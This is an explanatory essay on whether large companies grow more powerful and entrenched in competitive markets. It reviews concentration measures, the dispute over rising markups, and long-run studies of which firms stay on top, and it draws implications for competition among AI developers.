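# Do large companies become more powerful and entrenched even in highly competitive sectors? The historical evidence and what it implies for AI

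## The claim and what its words mean

In economics, competition is rivalry between firms for customers. The simplest textbook model has many small sellers of the same good, none of whom can charge more than the others without losing its buyers. In this model, a firm that grows large and then overcharges or lets its product decline attracts rivals that take its business. In real industries such as groceries, cars, software and mobile phones, firms compete hard for customers, yet a few very large ones often make most of the sales. Many people conclude that competition does little to stop big companies from becoming more powerful and harder to displace. People now use the same premise in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where a small number of companies train the most capable models.

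The claim has a strong form and a weak form, and writers shift between them. In the strong form, the largest firms keep gaining power and hold their positions even in industries where firms compete hard. In the weak form, competition does not reliably prevent this, because rivals sometimes unseat the leader and sometimes fail. One firm that dominated a competitive industry for decades would establish the weak form. A long list of fallen leaders would count heavily against the strong form, which is about what generally happens, but not against the weak form. The weak form gives a policymaker little to act on, though, without an estimate of how often leaders last and for how long.

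### Who holds the view, and who denies it

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, comes close to the strong form of the claim when it says AI brings compounding advantages that "systematically eliminate competition over time". The legal scholar Eric Posner, in Project Syndicate's *The AI Octopus*, expects AI to bring more economic concentration and corporate political power than anything before it, and calls that outcome "all but inevitable". He expects this because a handful of players will collude and coordinate. Firms that collude have stopped competing, so even if he is right, his argument doesn't show what happens when firms keep competing.

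Two other legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, give a version of the claim in which the firms compete throughout. As Goldstein and Salib (2026) summarize it before rejecting it in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, the leading AI companies raise enough capital to pay for training runs that rivals won't risk matching. They offer the resulting models cheaply or for free and gain huge numbers of users, whose data improve the models and attract more users, until rivals can no longer overcome a small early lead. Part of this argument rests on natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more. The rest is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Goldstein and Salib reply that other developers match the leaders about six months later at a fraction of the cost, and that user data no longer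 drive progress.

Most writers on the subject are more careful. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from a think tank at Georgetown University, says only that the commercial AI industry "seems poised to become less competitive over time". Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* warns that the industry will settle around a few incumbents if others cannot get access to data. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI systems might take over AI research and let one developer pull so far ahead that it "might be able to entrench a lasting advantage", but it also allows that strong commercial competition could put ever better models in everyone's hands. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, considers a further step, in which wealth is so concentrated that a small group in effect controls government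 policy. These are conditional, weak-form claims, and they could be right about AI even if most large firms of the past lost their positions.

The classic opposing view is that new firms keep displacing old ones. In *Creative Destruction*, Joseph Schumpeter (1950) argued that other economists focused on the wrong kind of competition. A neighbourhood shop has much less to fear from similar shops than from department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets, which offer something so much cheaper or better that they threaten its existence and not just its margins. Schumpeter wrote that a monopoly position, especially in manufacturing, is "no cushion to sleep on", and he thought the mere possibility of such an attack restrains even firms with no visible competitor.

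Schumpeter's claim that lasting monopoly is extremely rare is narrow. He defines a monopolist as a single seller facing demand that depends neither on its own actions nor on other firms' reactions, and hardly any company fits that definition. He makes an exception for sellers supported by public authority, and he grants that a single seller can keep its position for decades if it "does not behave like a monopolist". He also thinks large firms are usually the better producers, and growing concentration would not contradict his theory. But he denies that a leading firm can stop improving, keep charging high prices, and still hold its position.

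The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied this reasoning to Amazon, Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft in 2019. It listed earlier firms that commentators had thought unbeatable but that later fell, including the grocery chain A&P, the social network Myspace and the phone maker Nokia. The list shows that leaders can fall, but not how often, because Cato chose cases in which they did. *AI and the Economy* (2026) partly agrees with both sides. It says that AI creates strong incentives towards scale and concentration, but also helps newcomers challenge established leaders. Both claims can be true because "competition" and "power" each cover several different things.

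### Competition in the market and for the market

Competition *in* the market is rivalry between firms that sell at the same time, such as two petrol stations on the same road, mainly over price and quality. Competition *for* the market is rivalry to become the firm, or one of the few, that will supply most of it.

The second idea owes much to Harold Demsetz's 1968 article "Why Regulate Utilities?". According to Econlib's account of a lecture by the economist Paul Joskow, Demsetz's insight was that a natural monopoly can charge a competitive price without a regulator to set it, because firms can compete for the market beforehand. Suppose a town needs one set of water pipes. It asks ten companies what they would charge each household and gives the contract to the lowest bidder. The town then has a single supplier and, if the bidding was serious, a price near cost. But there may be no further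 rivalry. When the contract expires, the incumbent knows the pipes and the true costs better than any challenger, so a second auction may be much less competitive than the first.

So "highly competitive sector" is ambiguous. Firms may spend enormous sums to win a market in which, afterwards, customers have almost no choice.

### Concentration

Concentration is the share of sales, assets or profits that the largest firms hold, whoever they are. Economists have two common measures of it. The four-firm share adds up the market shares of the four largest firms:

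CR4 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares the percentage share of every firm in the market and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A firm with 40 percent of the market contributes 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each contribute 400 in total. The index ranges from near zero, for a market of very many small firms, to 10,000, for a single seller. The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) uses ten firms of equal size, which score ten times 10², or 1,000. In general, N equal firms score 10,000 divided by N.

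| Market shares (percent) | Four-firm share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten firms with 10 each | 40 | 1,000 |
| Four firms with 25 each | 100 | 2,500 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 9,412 |

The last three markets have the same four-firm share, although the bottom one is effectively a monopoly. *Using the Herfindahl Index to Measure Concentration* (1982) criticizes the four-firm share for missing such differences and for leaving out every company below the top four.

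American antitrust agencies use the HHI to assess mergers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), they generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger is likely to enhance market power if it adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. If two of the ten equal firms merge, the index rises from 1,000 to 1,200, still well below 1,800. If the two smallest firms in the 40-30-20-10 market merge, it rises from 3,000 to 3,400, so the presumption applies.

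Measured concentration depends on how the analyst defines the market. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, notes that Jeff Bezos told Congress in 2020 that Amazon had less than 1 percent of a $25 trillion global market. Amazon's share of online shopping in the United States is far larger. The same problem arises in AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, puts the index for developers of frontier models at around 490 in 2025, about the same as for a market of twenty equal firms. But its data for that year include 164 "frontier" models, which is a broad use of the term. Goldstein and Salib count only three or four companies at the frontier. Any market with five or fewer firms scores at least 2,000, so the industry is highly concentrated under the narrow definition and far below the threshold for high concentration under the broad one.

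### Market power, entrenchment and political power

Market power is the ability to hold price above cost, or quality below the competitive level, without losing the business. The usual measure on the price side is the markup, which is price divided by marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit):

markup = P / MC

A table-tennis ball that costs 5 cents to make and sells for 15 cents has a markup of 3. When price equals marginal cost, the markup is 1.

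A company can have a high markup and still make no profit, because a markup compares price with marginal cost and leaves out fixed costs. Suppose the factory costs $10 million and makes 100 million balls before it wears out. Each ball then has to bring in 10 cents above its 5-cent marginal cost to pay for the building. If the owner charges 15 cents, the markup is 3 and the profit is zero. AI developers have a similar cost structure, since training a frontier model is very expensive and answering one more question is cheap. A wide gap between their prices and their running costs is therefore weak evidence of high profit on its own.

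Quality is harder to measure than price, but it belongs in the definition, especially for products that people use for free. In its draft merger guidelines of April 2026, the European Commission counts power over quality, innovation and investment as market power, alongside power over price (National Law Review, *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, 2026). A user's ability to leave also matters more than the number of brands available. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that people can contest a company's power only if they can in practice negotiate, switch provider or have a decision reviewed, and that the existence of another product does not by itself give them this ability.

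Entrenchment means that a firm keeps its leading position over time even though others try to take it. A firm that leads a dying trade nobody wants to enter doesn't count as entrenched, because no challenger has tested it. The Commission's draft makes the entrenchment of a dominant position a separate ground for objecting to a merger, which suggests that regulators also distinguish entrenchment from a large market share.

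Political power is a firm's ability to shape the laws, enforcement and public decisions that bind it and its rivals. *AI monopolies*, published in Economic Policy, warns of one route to this power, regulatory capture, in which AI monopolies grow strong enough to steer their own regulation. This causal claim needs separate evidence, because a high market share does not show that a firm can steer its regulators.

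### How these properties come apart

Two factories make identical table-tennis balls at a marginal cost of 5 cents, and each is large enough to supply every buyer. Both charge 9 cents. One owner drops to 8.9 cents and takes all the orders, the other answers with 8.8, and neither has a reason to stop until the price reaches 5 cents. The market is extremely concentrated, with an HHI of 5,000, but the markup is 1 and neither owner has any power over price. Goldstein and Salib define market power as control of a whole market by one firm or a small handful, so both owners would have it under their definition. The price falls to marginal cost only under strict conditions: identical goods, ample capacity, buyers who see both prices, and no secret agreement.

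Goldstein and Salib use a similar factory to argue that the prospect of fierce price competition can keep a second firm from entering a market. At a price of 5 cents, neither owner ever recovers the cost of the building. An investor who foresees this will not build the second factory, which leaves the first owner free to raise the price.

A company can also have market power without being large. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, in *Business Concentration around the World*, mention a modest-sized rental company that has a near-monopoly in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. They think it probably has more market power than most Starbucks or Walmart stores. A student who wants to walk to class has few other landlords to choose from, whereas someone who dislikes the price of a Starbucks coffee can usually buy coffee from another shop nearby. The rental company's share of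 American housing is close to zero, so it would not stand out in any national statistic.

A market's HHI can stay the same while its leader changes. If the leader always has 60 percent of sales and four smaller firms have 10 percent each, the HHI is 4,000 every year, even if a newcomer with a better product takes over the 60 percent every five years and the old leader shrinks or closes. An economist who looked only at the index would see twenty years of unbroken dominance, although four different companies had led the market. Customers might still have overpaid all four, since a leader that will lose its place in five years can charge a high markup until then. A market with a low HHI can also have a lasting leader. If one firm has 19 percent of a market and nine others have 9 percent each, the HHI is only 1,090, but the same firm could stay in front for half a century.

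Political power doesn't follow size closely either. A company with forty employees might make the only sensor that satisfies a safety rule because its engineers advised the agency that wrote the rule. That company would have more say over its regulator than many firms a thousand times larger. In a real case from the 1930s, small American grocery businesses prevailed over large chains. A&P owned nearly 16,000 stores by 1929, according to an estimate that Cato cites. Independent grocers and wholesalers lobbied against the chains, and in 1936 Congress passed the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricted the discounts that large buyers like A&P could get from suppliers. The grocers had that influence only together, as a numerous group with a shared grievance.

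The claim that large companies become more powerful and entrenched even under competition therefore involves four questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

1. Does production concentrate? This is about shares, whoever holds them. Across the whole economy the trend is upward: in six countries with long sales records, Ma and colleagues find that the top 1 percent of firms went from around half of all sales in the 1950s to roughly 80 percent in the 2010s.
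2. Do the same firms stay on top? An answer requires names, and a record of what became of each leader once others tried to replace it.
3. Does competition cause this? Mergers, collusion and government protection can also produce large and lasting firms, and where they did, the fault lies with too little competition.
4. Does size become political power, so that large firms can change the rules that would otherwise limit them?

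## Concentration: has production moved into fewer firms?

American tax returns provide one of the longest records of company size. The Internal Revenue Service has published tables of corporations sorted by size since 1918, and Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann digitized a century of them for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024). Large firms' share of American business rose persistently over that time. Economists agree much less on whether customers now have fewer sellers to choose from or pay prices further above cost.

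### A century of American tax tables

The tables group corporations into size bins, without naming them, and give the number of firms in each bin and their combined assets, sales or income. The cutoff for the top 1 percent usually falls inside a bin, so the share of the top 1 percent has to be estimated.

Suppose a table covers 1,000 firms with $1 billion of assets between them. The top 1 percent is then ten firms. Six firms in the highest bin own $600 million together, twenty firms in the next bin own $300 million, and the other 974 firms own the remaining $100 million. The simplest estimate takes the whole top bin and four twentieths of the next one:

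600 + (4/20) × 300 = $660 million, or 66 percent

This comes out slightly too low, because the four largest firms in the second bin own more than a fifth of its assets. Kwon and colleagues' main method allows for that by estimating how sizes are spread within the bins. For each bin's lower threshold y they calculate

b = (average size of all firms above y) / y

In a Pareto distribution, which has a few giants and many small members, b is the same at every threshold. If firms above $10 million average $30 million, b is 3, and firms above $100 million average $300 million. Real company sizes follow this pattern only roughly, so the method lets b vary from bin to bin and fits a smooth curve through the values. The choice of method matters little here, since the two sets of results have a correlation above 0.99.

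The top 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The top 0.1 percent's share of assets rose from 47 to 88 percent over the same period. Shares of sales are lower but also rose, from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018 for the top 1 percent. Most of the lost share came from companies in the middle of the distribution, because the smaller half of all corporations never held much.

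The top 1 percent is a large group, however, and it has grown. The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the group went from about 4,600 companies to about 58,000. Adding many tiny firms could raise the group's share even if nothing happened to the big ones, because more companies would then count as top. Kwon and colleagues check for this by measuring the top 1 percent's share within the top 10 percent, which tiny firms hardly affect, and by tracking the share of a fixed number of businesses, such as the largest 5,000. Both measures rise as well. Studies of only the twenty or so biggest companies tend to find weaker trends. According to Ma and colleagues, the largest 1,000 American companies now take roughly half of all company revenue.

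The timing differed by sector. This table gives the top 1 percent's average share of corporate assets in each decade, in percent, from Kwon and colleagues:

| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72 | 74 | 85 | 93 | 97 |
| Manufacturing | 67 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
| Mining | 54 | 59 | 78 | 89 | 93 |
| Services | 46 | 46 | 57 | 80 | 87 |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49 | 44 | 54 | 74 | 86 |
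| Construction | 42 | 34 | 43 | 49 | 63 |
| Agriculture | 33 | 36 | 31 | 41 | 47 |

Concentration in manufacturing rose 18 points between the 1930s and the 1970s, and 10 points in the next forty years. In retail and wholesale trade, it rose 5 points in the first period and 32 in the second. Causes that date from around 1980, such as weaker merger control or the internet, therefore can't explain why manufacturing concentrated fastest before then. Globalization doesn't explain the early rise either, because American foreign trade did not grow relative to the economy in the first half of the twentieth century.

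Profit margins have no comparable trend. Pre-tax income as a share of sales collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, slid until the 1980s and has risen slightly since. The top 1 percent of firms earn higher margins than the rest, but the gap has not noticeably widened. If large companies had used their growing share to overcharge, it would probably show up in their margins. Margins are only weak evidence, though, because a company with a high markup can still earn little profit.

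### Other rich countries, and the puzzle of employment

Ma and colleagues later added ten more countries, and the rise appears in nearly all of them. Their headline figure of about 80 percent of sales by the 2010s is rounded and covers six countries that differ somewhat. *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the top 1 percent's share at about 73 percent in Germany by 2020, 80 percent in the United States and nearly 87 percent in Switzerland. The Swiss figure is probably too high to compare with the others. In an earlier draft, Ma and colleagues note that Swiss tables include foreign sales, and that recorded sales grew from about 2.5 to 5.5 times the country's GDP between 1995 and 2020. German tables leave out foreign sales, so they may understate the weight of multinationals.

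Other countries have records of profits or capital instead of sales. In Australia, the top 1 percent of companies doubled their share of corporate profits from about 40 percent in the 1940s to about 80 percent in 2000, and their share has been flat since. Manufacturing concentrated later in South Korea, which also industrialized late. The 100 largest manufacturers there increased their share of manufacturing output from around 20 percent in the early 1970s to 45 percent by the early 2010s.

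Employment did not concentrate nearly as much as sales. The largest 1 percent of firms by number of employees had roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century. In France their share fell from nearly 65 percent around 1970 to 55 percent in 2020, while in the United States it rose slowly from 55 percent in 1979 to around 60 percent. Retail and wholesale trade are the exception, with jobs concentrating almost as much as sales.

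In standard production theory, sales, capital and jobs concentrate together, because a firm that buys more machines normally needs more people to work with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that automation broke this link. Over the century machinery became cheaper relative to labour, which made replacing workers more attractive. But automating a plant has a large fixed cost, which only a big producer can spread over enough units. Suppose a packing line costs $10 million and saves 50 cents per unit. A company that makes 100 million units a year recovers the money in less than three months, whereas one that makes a million units a year needs twenty years. Only the big company installs the line. Its costs then fall and its sales and machinery grow, while its payroll barely changes.

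Shops were harder to automate than factories. A retail chain also benefits from cheaper capital, but it has had to hire people for each new store, so its share of jobs rises with its share of sales. In America, capital per worker has grown much more in manufacturing than in trade since the 1940s, which fits this account.

A company's sales per worker can also rise because it raises its prices or hands its cleaning and catering to contractors. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the researchers examined rising markups and outsourcing and found that neither fully explains the evidence. They present automation as a likely candidate but do not claim to have proved it.

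### Counts that show little or no rise

The economist John Kay came to a very different conclusion from older data. Kay, in *Size and Scale*, argued that concentration has no general tendency to rise or fall, and gave the share of the 100 largest manufacturers in each country's manufacturing output (percent of net output):

| Country | 1918 | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 33 | 33 |
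| Japan | 23 | 22 | 21 |
| Germany | 17 | 30 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 40 | 36 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Kay's table covers only manufacturing, where the American tax data also show concentration rising more slowly after the 1970s. Ma and colleagues likewise find that the share of Britain's 100 largest manufacturers levelled off after the 1980s. But large American firms gained most in shops and services after 1970, so manufacturing there was not representative of the wider economy, as Kay had assumed it was.

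Tracking only the top 100 firms also misses growth among those just below them. The United States had about 302,000 manufacturing corporations in 1990, so the top 1 percent was about 3,000 companies. Those ranked 101st to 3,000th could all have gained at the expense of smaller firms without changing Kay's figure. The level of concentration also depends on whether it is measured by assets or output. In the historical sources that Kwon and colleagues collected, the top 100 American manufacturers held more than half of manufacturing assets by the 1970s, compared with Kay's figure of a third of net output, presumably because big manufacturers own more plant per dollar of output.

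Some of the conflict remains after these adjustments. In Kay's data, Germany's largest manufacturers lost 7 points between 1970 and 1990, while Ma and colleagues' German data show no such reversal. Ma and colleagues don't cover Japan, where concentration did not rise between 1918 and 1990. Kay attributes Japan's stability to the rarity of mergers there, and the rises in Britain and the United States to waves of mergers.

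*Trends in Aggregate Concentration in the United States* (White 2002) found that concentration across the whole American economy fell in the 1980s and early 1990s and then rose modestly. *What Has Been Happening to Aggregate Concentration in the U.S. Economy* (White and Yang 2017) found that it rose moderately after the mid-1990s, but not above its level in the early 1980s. White and Yang relied mostly on employment and payroll, where Ma and colleagues would also expect little change. But they also used the profits of the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue, and flat employment can't explain their result for profits.

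The trend is also weaker when industries are defined more narrowly. In *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes a radical overhaul of antitrust law, compared 851 industries in the American economic census. It found that the average four-firm share rose from 34.3 percent in 2002 to 35.3 percent in 2017. Concentration rose in 55 percent of the industries and fell in 45 percent. Among industries that began with a four-firm share of at least 60 percent, the average fell by 4 points. Some of that fall is probably chance, because a group chosen for high shares in one year will include industries whose shares were only temporarily high.

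ITIF's simple average weights all industries equally, so it can hide rising concentration in the industries where most production takes place. In Kwon and colleagues' census series for manufacturing, concentration rises more when larger industries get more weight. Yet ITIF also found that industries with a four-firm share below 50 percent supplied 80 percent of business output in 2017, up from 62 percent in 2002. This period is short, but it falls within the decades when many commentators thought monopoly was spreading.

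American census figures also leave out the foreign producers whose imports compete with domestic goods. ITIF cites an estimate that in manufacturing industries with high imports, the share held by the eight largest firms rose by 6.7 percentage points between 1997 and 2012, but by only 1.6 points when the calculation includes imports.

### National shares and the choices buyers have

National concentration can rise even as individual buyers gain more sellers to choose from. In *The Growth of Big Business* (Conversable Economist, 2026), the economist Timothy Taylor compares a market of 3,143 firms, one in each American county, with a market of five firms that all compete in every county. If people shop in their own county, they have one seller to choose from in the first market and five in the second.

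If each county had its own single firm, all of equal size, the national HHI would be about 3, although every county would be a monopoly with an HHI of 10,000. If five chains then replaced the local firms and divided every county equally, the national HHI would rise to 2,000 and each county's would fall to 2,000. The same change would therefore appear as a steep rise in concentration in national data and a steep fall in county data.

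When a chain expands, its effect on local concentration depends on whether it joins the existing sellers or replaces them. If every county had one local firm and a single chain replaced them all, the national index would rise to 10,000 and the county indexes would not change. A 2021 study by Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, which Kwon and colleagues cite, found that concentration fell in local markets while it rose nationally. Large firms had expanded into more places and added competition there.

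The same thing can happen across products. Suppose one company makes all the country's razors and another makes all its batteries. If each enters the other's business and takes half the sales, both markets go from one seller to two, although the same two companies still make all the razors and batteries. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2021) measured American concentration from 1994 to 2019 in narrow markets, grouping products that consumers treat as substitutes, as is done in antitrust cases. Concentration fell in many of these markets while broader measures of concentration rose.

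The tax tables can't show this, because they assign each company, with all its sales, to the single industry that brings in most of its revenue. Kwon and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to know how much production takes place inside large organizations. An antitrust official deciding whether shoppers can switch brands needs data on narrow markets instead. The local and product studies cover only recent decades, so they cannot show what happened to buyers' choices during the rise of big manufacturers before 1970. They also provide little reassurance where a large firm's main market is already national, as it is for most software.

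### The dispute over markups

Markups measure market power more directly than shares do, but companies don't publish their marginal costs. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, inferred them from the accounts of American listed companies with this formula:

markup = θ × sales / cost of goods sold

Cost of goods sold is the direct cost of production, such as materials and factory wages. θ is the output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 percent more of those direct inputs. The formula assumes that firms minimize costs and can adjust the inputs freely. With θ at 0.85, a company with $100 million in sales has a markup of 1.21 if its direct costs are $70 million and 1.60 if they are $53 million.

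The paper's results for the whole economy are similar. The average markup rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, while the median firm's markup did not change. Companies that already had high markups raised them further, and sales moved towards those companies. This shift in sales accounts for about two thirds of the increase in the average markup.

Direct costs can also shrink because a firm replaces workers with software and machines, whose costs accountants record elsewhere. θ should then fall too and cancel the effect, so the result depends heavily on estimating θ correctly. ProMarket's *Are Markups Increasing* (2018) made a similar objection to an early version of the paper, arguing that the trends came from a change in how firms produce and not from market power.

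The most damaging criticism concerns the data rather than the formula. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, a comment with the same title as the original article, found that the original code dropped 27 percent of the available observations. The article did not disclose this. Most of the dropped observations came from companies that had not reported selling, general and administrative expenses as a separate item, which the formula doesn't need. Companies that have not consistently reported it include Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS. These companies tend to have low markups, increasingly so over time, so leaving them out made the average markup rise faster.

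With those observations restored, the average still reaches a similar level in 2016, but almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance. The database counts a lender's interest income as sales and usually leaves its interest payments out of direct costs. As a result, the estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, rises from about 2.7 in 2011 to 21 in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rises from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. Within individual firms, markups fell on average.

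De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025. *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味* (himaginary, 2025), a post on a Japanese economics blog, quotes their summary. They argue that the critics' result comes entirely from a few small drug companies with costs but almost no sales, which distort the estimate of θ for a large part of manufacturing. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry, and their result hardly changed. They say De Loecker and colleagues had removed only the drug companies with low markups and kept those with implausibly high ones.

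The critics have the better case on the headline number. The missing observations are documented, and the finding should not depend on whether a company itemizes its administrative costs. The wider argument about market power continues. ITIF's *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026) reports that the economists Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu also found serious measurement problems in this research. Baker and Scott Morton, writing in ProMarket, defend the view that American market power has grown, pointing out that several studies had reached that conclusion using different methods with different weaknesses.

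Both sides of the original dispute find that sales have shifted towards firms with high markups and that the highest markups have risen, although the critics estimate that rise at about half the original figure. Neither side finds an increase at the median firm. Smaller firms tended to have higher markups in every sector, according to the abstract of an early version of the original paper, which himaginary reproduces. The growth of the top 1 percent and of high markups may therefore involve largely different companies.

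### Rising shares and market power

A company can gain market share by selling a better or cheaper product, which helps customers, or by buying its rivals, which may hurt customers. Concentration figures don't distinguish between the two, so Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power.

Output helps to show whether rising concentration reflects market power, because a firm that exploits market power usually sells less at a higher price. Becker Friedman Institute's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023) reports that the American industries with the largest increases in concentration also had faster growth in real output. Concentration rose along with spending on research and information technology, and it had no significant relationship with the number of federal antitrust cases or the antitrust division's budget. These findings make it hard to attribute the century-long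 rise mainly to growing market power or weaker enforcement, though either may still matter in a particular industry. According to ITIF, the four largest firms in American wireless telecommunications increased their share of sales from 63 to 86 percent between 2002 and 2017, and prices fell by 31 percent between 2011 and 2020. These figures don't show whether prices would have fallen further with more carriers.

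The tax tables also leave open whether the same companies stayed at the top, because individual returns are confidential.

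## Entrenchment: do the same firms stay on top?

Lists of the largest companies name individual firms, which the tax tables do not, but they are easy to misread. Procter & Gamble, Shell and Siemens were already giants before the First World War and are still very large. Tracing today's big companies backwards turns up many such histories but misses the giants that failed, because they are no longer on the list. This error, called survivor bias, can make it seem that giants rarely fall.

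A list of the largest companies can be full of old firms even if most old giants failed, as Hannah (1999) points out in *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"*, a study of the largest industrial companies of the early twentieth century. The firms on the list may have been small for most of their lives and grown large late, while earlier giants failed. To learn how giants usually fare, researchers have to select them at the start of a period and follow all of them forward.

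### The hundred giants of 1912

Hannah's list contains nearly every mining and manufacturing company in the world whose shares were worth at least $26 million in 1912. It has a hundred companies, more than half of them American. On average they had existed as corporations for 32 years, and they had survived the bust that followed the merger boom of around 1900, so the list is biased towards sturdy firms.

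Hannah compared each company's stock market value in 1995 with its value in 1912, after adjusting for the rise in American share prices. A score of 1 means the company kept pace with the market. The smallest firm on the list had to be worth about $3 billion in 1995 to score 1. If another company had bought the firm, Hannah used the purchase price, adjusted the same way. The method favors the giants because it counts a company that issued new shares to buy others as having grown.

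By 1995, 48 of the hundred had disappeared as independent companies, and 29 had gone through bankruptcy, nationalization, breakup or something similar. Only 28 had survived and outgrown the market, and 19 still ranked among the world's hundred largest industrial firms. The median score was 0.4, but a few very successful companies such as Du Pont and Procter & Gamble raised the average to between 1.0 and 1.4, depending on how one values the companies that disappeared. People also remember these successes better than companies such as Central Leather or Cudahy Packing.

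Some of the decline had little to do with rivals. Coal and textile giants shrank along with their industries, and several European firms lost their assets to governments or in wars. But companies with the same opportunities also fared very differently. In electrical engineering, a growing industry, three of the five giants scored above 3.3, while Westinghouse scored 0.7 and the German company AEG 0.3. A leader might also shrink on purpose, by charging high prices and gradually losing market share to competitors, as the economist George Stigler suggested U.S. Steel did. Hannah found little sign of such planning in the companies' histories, which mostly describe managers struggling with falling profits.

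The giants still lasted far longer than ordinary companies. A quarter of them had disappeared after 33 years, and nearly half after more than 80. By comparison, English joint-stock companies of the 1880s had a half-life of about seven years.

Louçã and Mendonça (2002), in *Steady change*, followed the 200 largest American manufacturers through the twentieth century and similarly found that the largest firms at the end were mostly different companies from those at the beginning. Turnover came in bursts in particular industries and increased over time.

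### A generation that stayed while its members changed

*Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) traces the origins of the largest American industrial companies on lists from 1917, 1955 and 2018. On all three lists, the founding dates cluster between 1880 and 1920. Companies founded in those four decades made up 55 percent of the top industrials in 1955 and 35 percent in 2018. The median age of the largest industrials therefore rose from 30 in 1917 to 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018.

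Most of the largest companies had not kept their position for a century, though a reader who saw only those ages would probably infer that they had. Ma and colleagues compared the 388 largest industrials of 1955 with the 388 industrial companies among the thousand largest American firms of 2018. Only 21 percent of the 1955 group remained on the 2018 list. Another 21 percent had become part of a company on that list, as Quaker Oats became part of PepsiCo. Foreign firms, which don't qualify for the list, had bought a further 22 percent.

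Other companies of the same age replaced those that dropped off the list. In 1955, 37 of the top industrial companies had been founded in the 1910s. Only nine of them were still on the list in 2018, but that list had 38 companies founded in that decade. Of the 137 companies on the 2018 list founded between 1880 and 1920, 87 had not been among the largest 388 in 1955. These 87 include Harley-Davidson, Xerox, Clorox and the steelmaker Nucor. Hannah warned about such old companies, which look like lasting giants but were small for much of their lives.

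A half-life makes survival figures from different periods comparable. It is the time in which half of a group would lose its place if the same fraction dropped out every year. If a share S of the group remains after T years, then

yearly loss = 1 − S^(1/T)

half-life = T × ln 2 / (−ln S)

With S at 0.21 and T at 63 years, the yearly loss is about 2.4 percent and the half-life is about 28 years. If we also count companies that survived inside an acquirer on the list, S is 0.42, the yearly loss falls to about 1.4 percent, and the half-life rises to about 50 years. The table applies the same formula to figures from Hannah and from Ma and colleagues.

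| Group at the start | Share left (percent) | Years | Yearly loss (percent) | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 giants, still in the world's top 100 | 19 | 83 | 2.0 | 35 |
| 1912 giants, still independent | 52 | 83 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 1955 American industrials, still on the list | 21 | 63 | 2.4 | 28 |
| The same, with those inside acquirers on the list | 42 | 63 | 1.4 | 50 |
| 1955 American retailers and wholesalers, still in the top 50 | 18 | 63 | 2.7 | 25 |

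The formula assumes a constant rate of loss, which we can't confirm from two lists 63 years apart. The longer figure for 1955 industrials also depends on whether an acquired company counts as surviving. When PepsiCo bought Quaker Oats, Quaker lost its independence, but shoppers faced the same strong brand under a new owner. National Steel, by contrast, went to U.S. Steel in a bankruptcy sale, which is hard to call survival. For this reason, Ma and colleagues warn that the wider count may overstate persistence.

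### Why one generation could last

The founding years of the top American industrial firms clustered in the same period in 2018 as in 1955, so the top firms had grown older. Founding years cluster on any single list of top companies, even if no generation of firms was exceptional, because very young firms have not had time to grow large and most very old ones no longer exist. But if that were the only cause, the cluster would have moved forward with time, and the top firms of 2018 would have been about as old as those of 1955.

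Ma and colleagues explain this with a model in which every company sells the same good at a market price that none of them controls. A newcomer pays to enter and then discovers how productive it is. From then on its productivity has three parts:

log productivity = permanent quality + learning × age + accumulated luck

Luck changes every year and fades slowly. A company that can no longer expect to cover its overheads closes.

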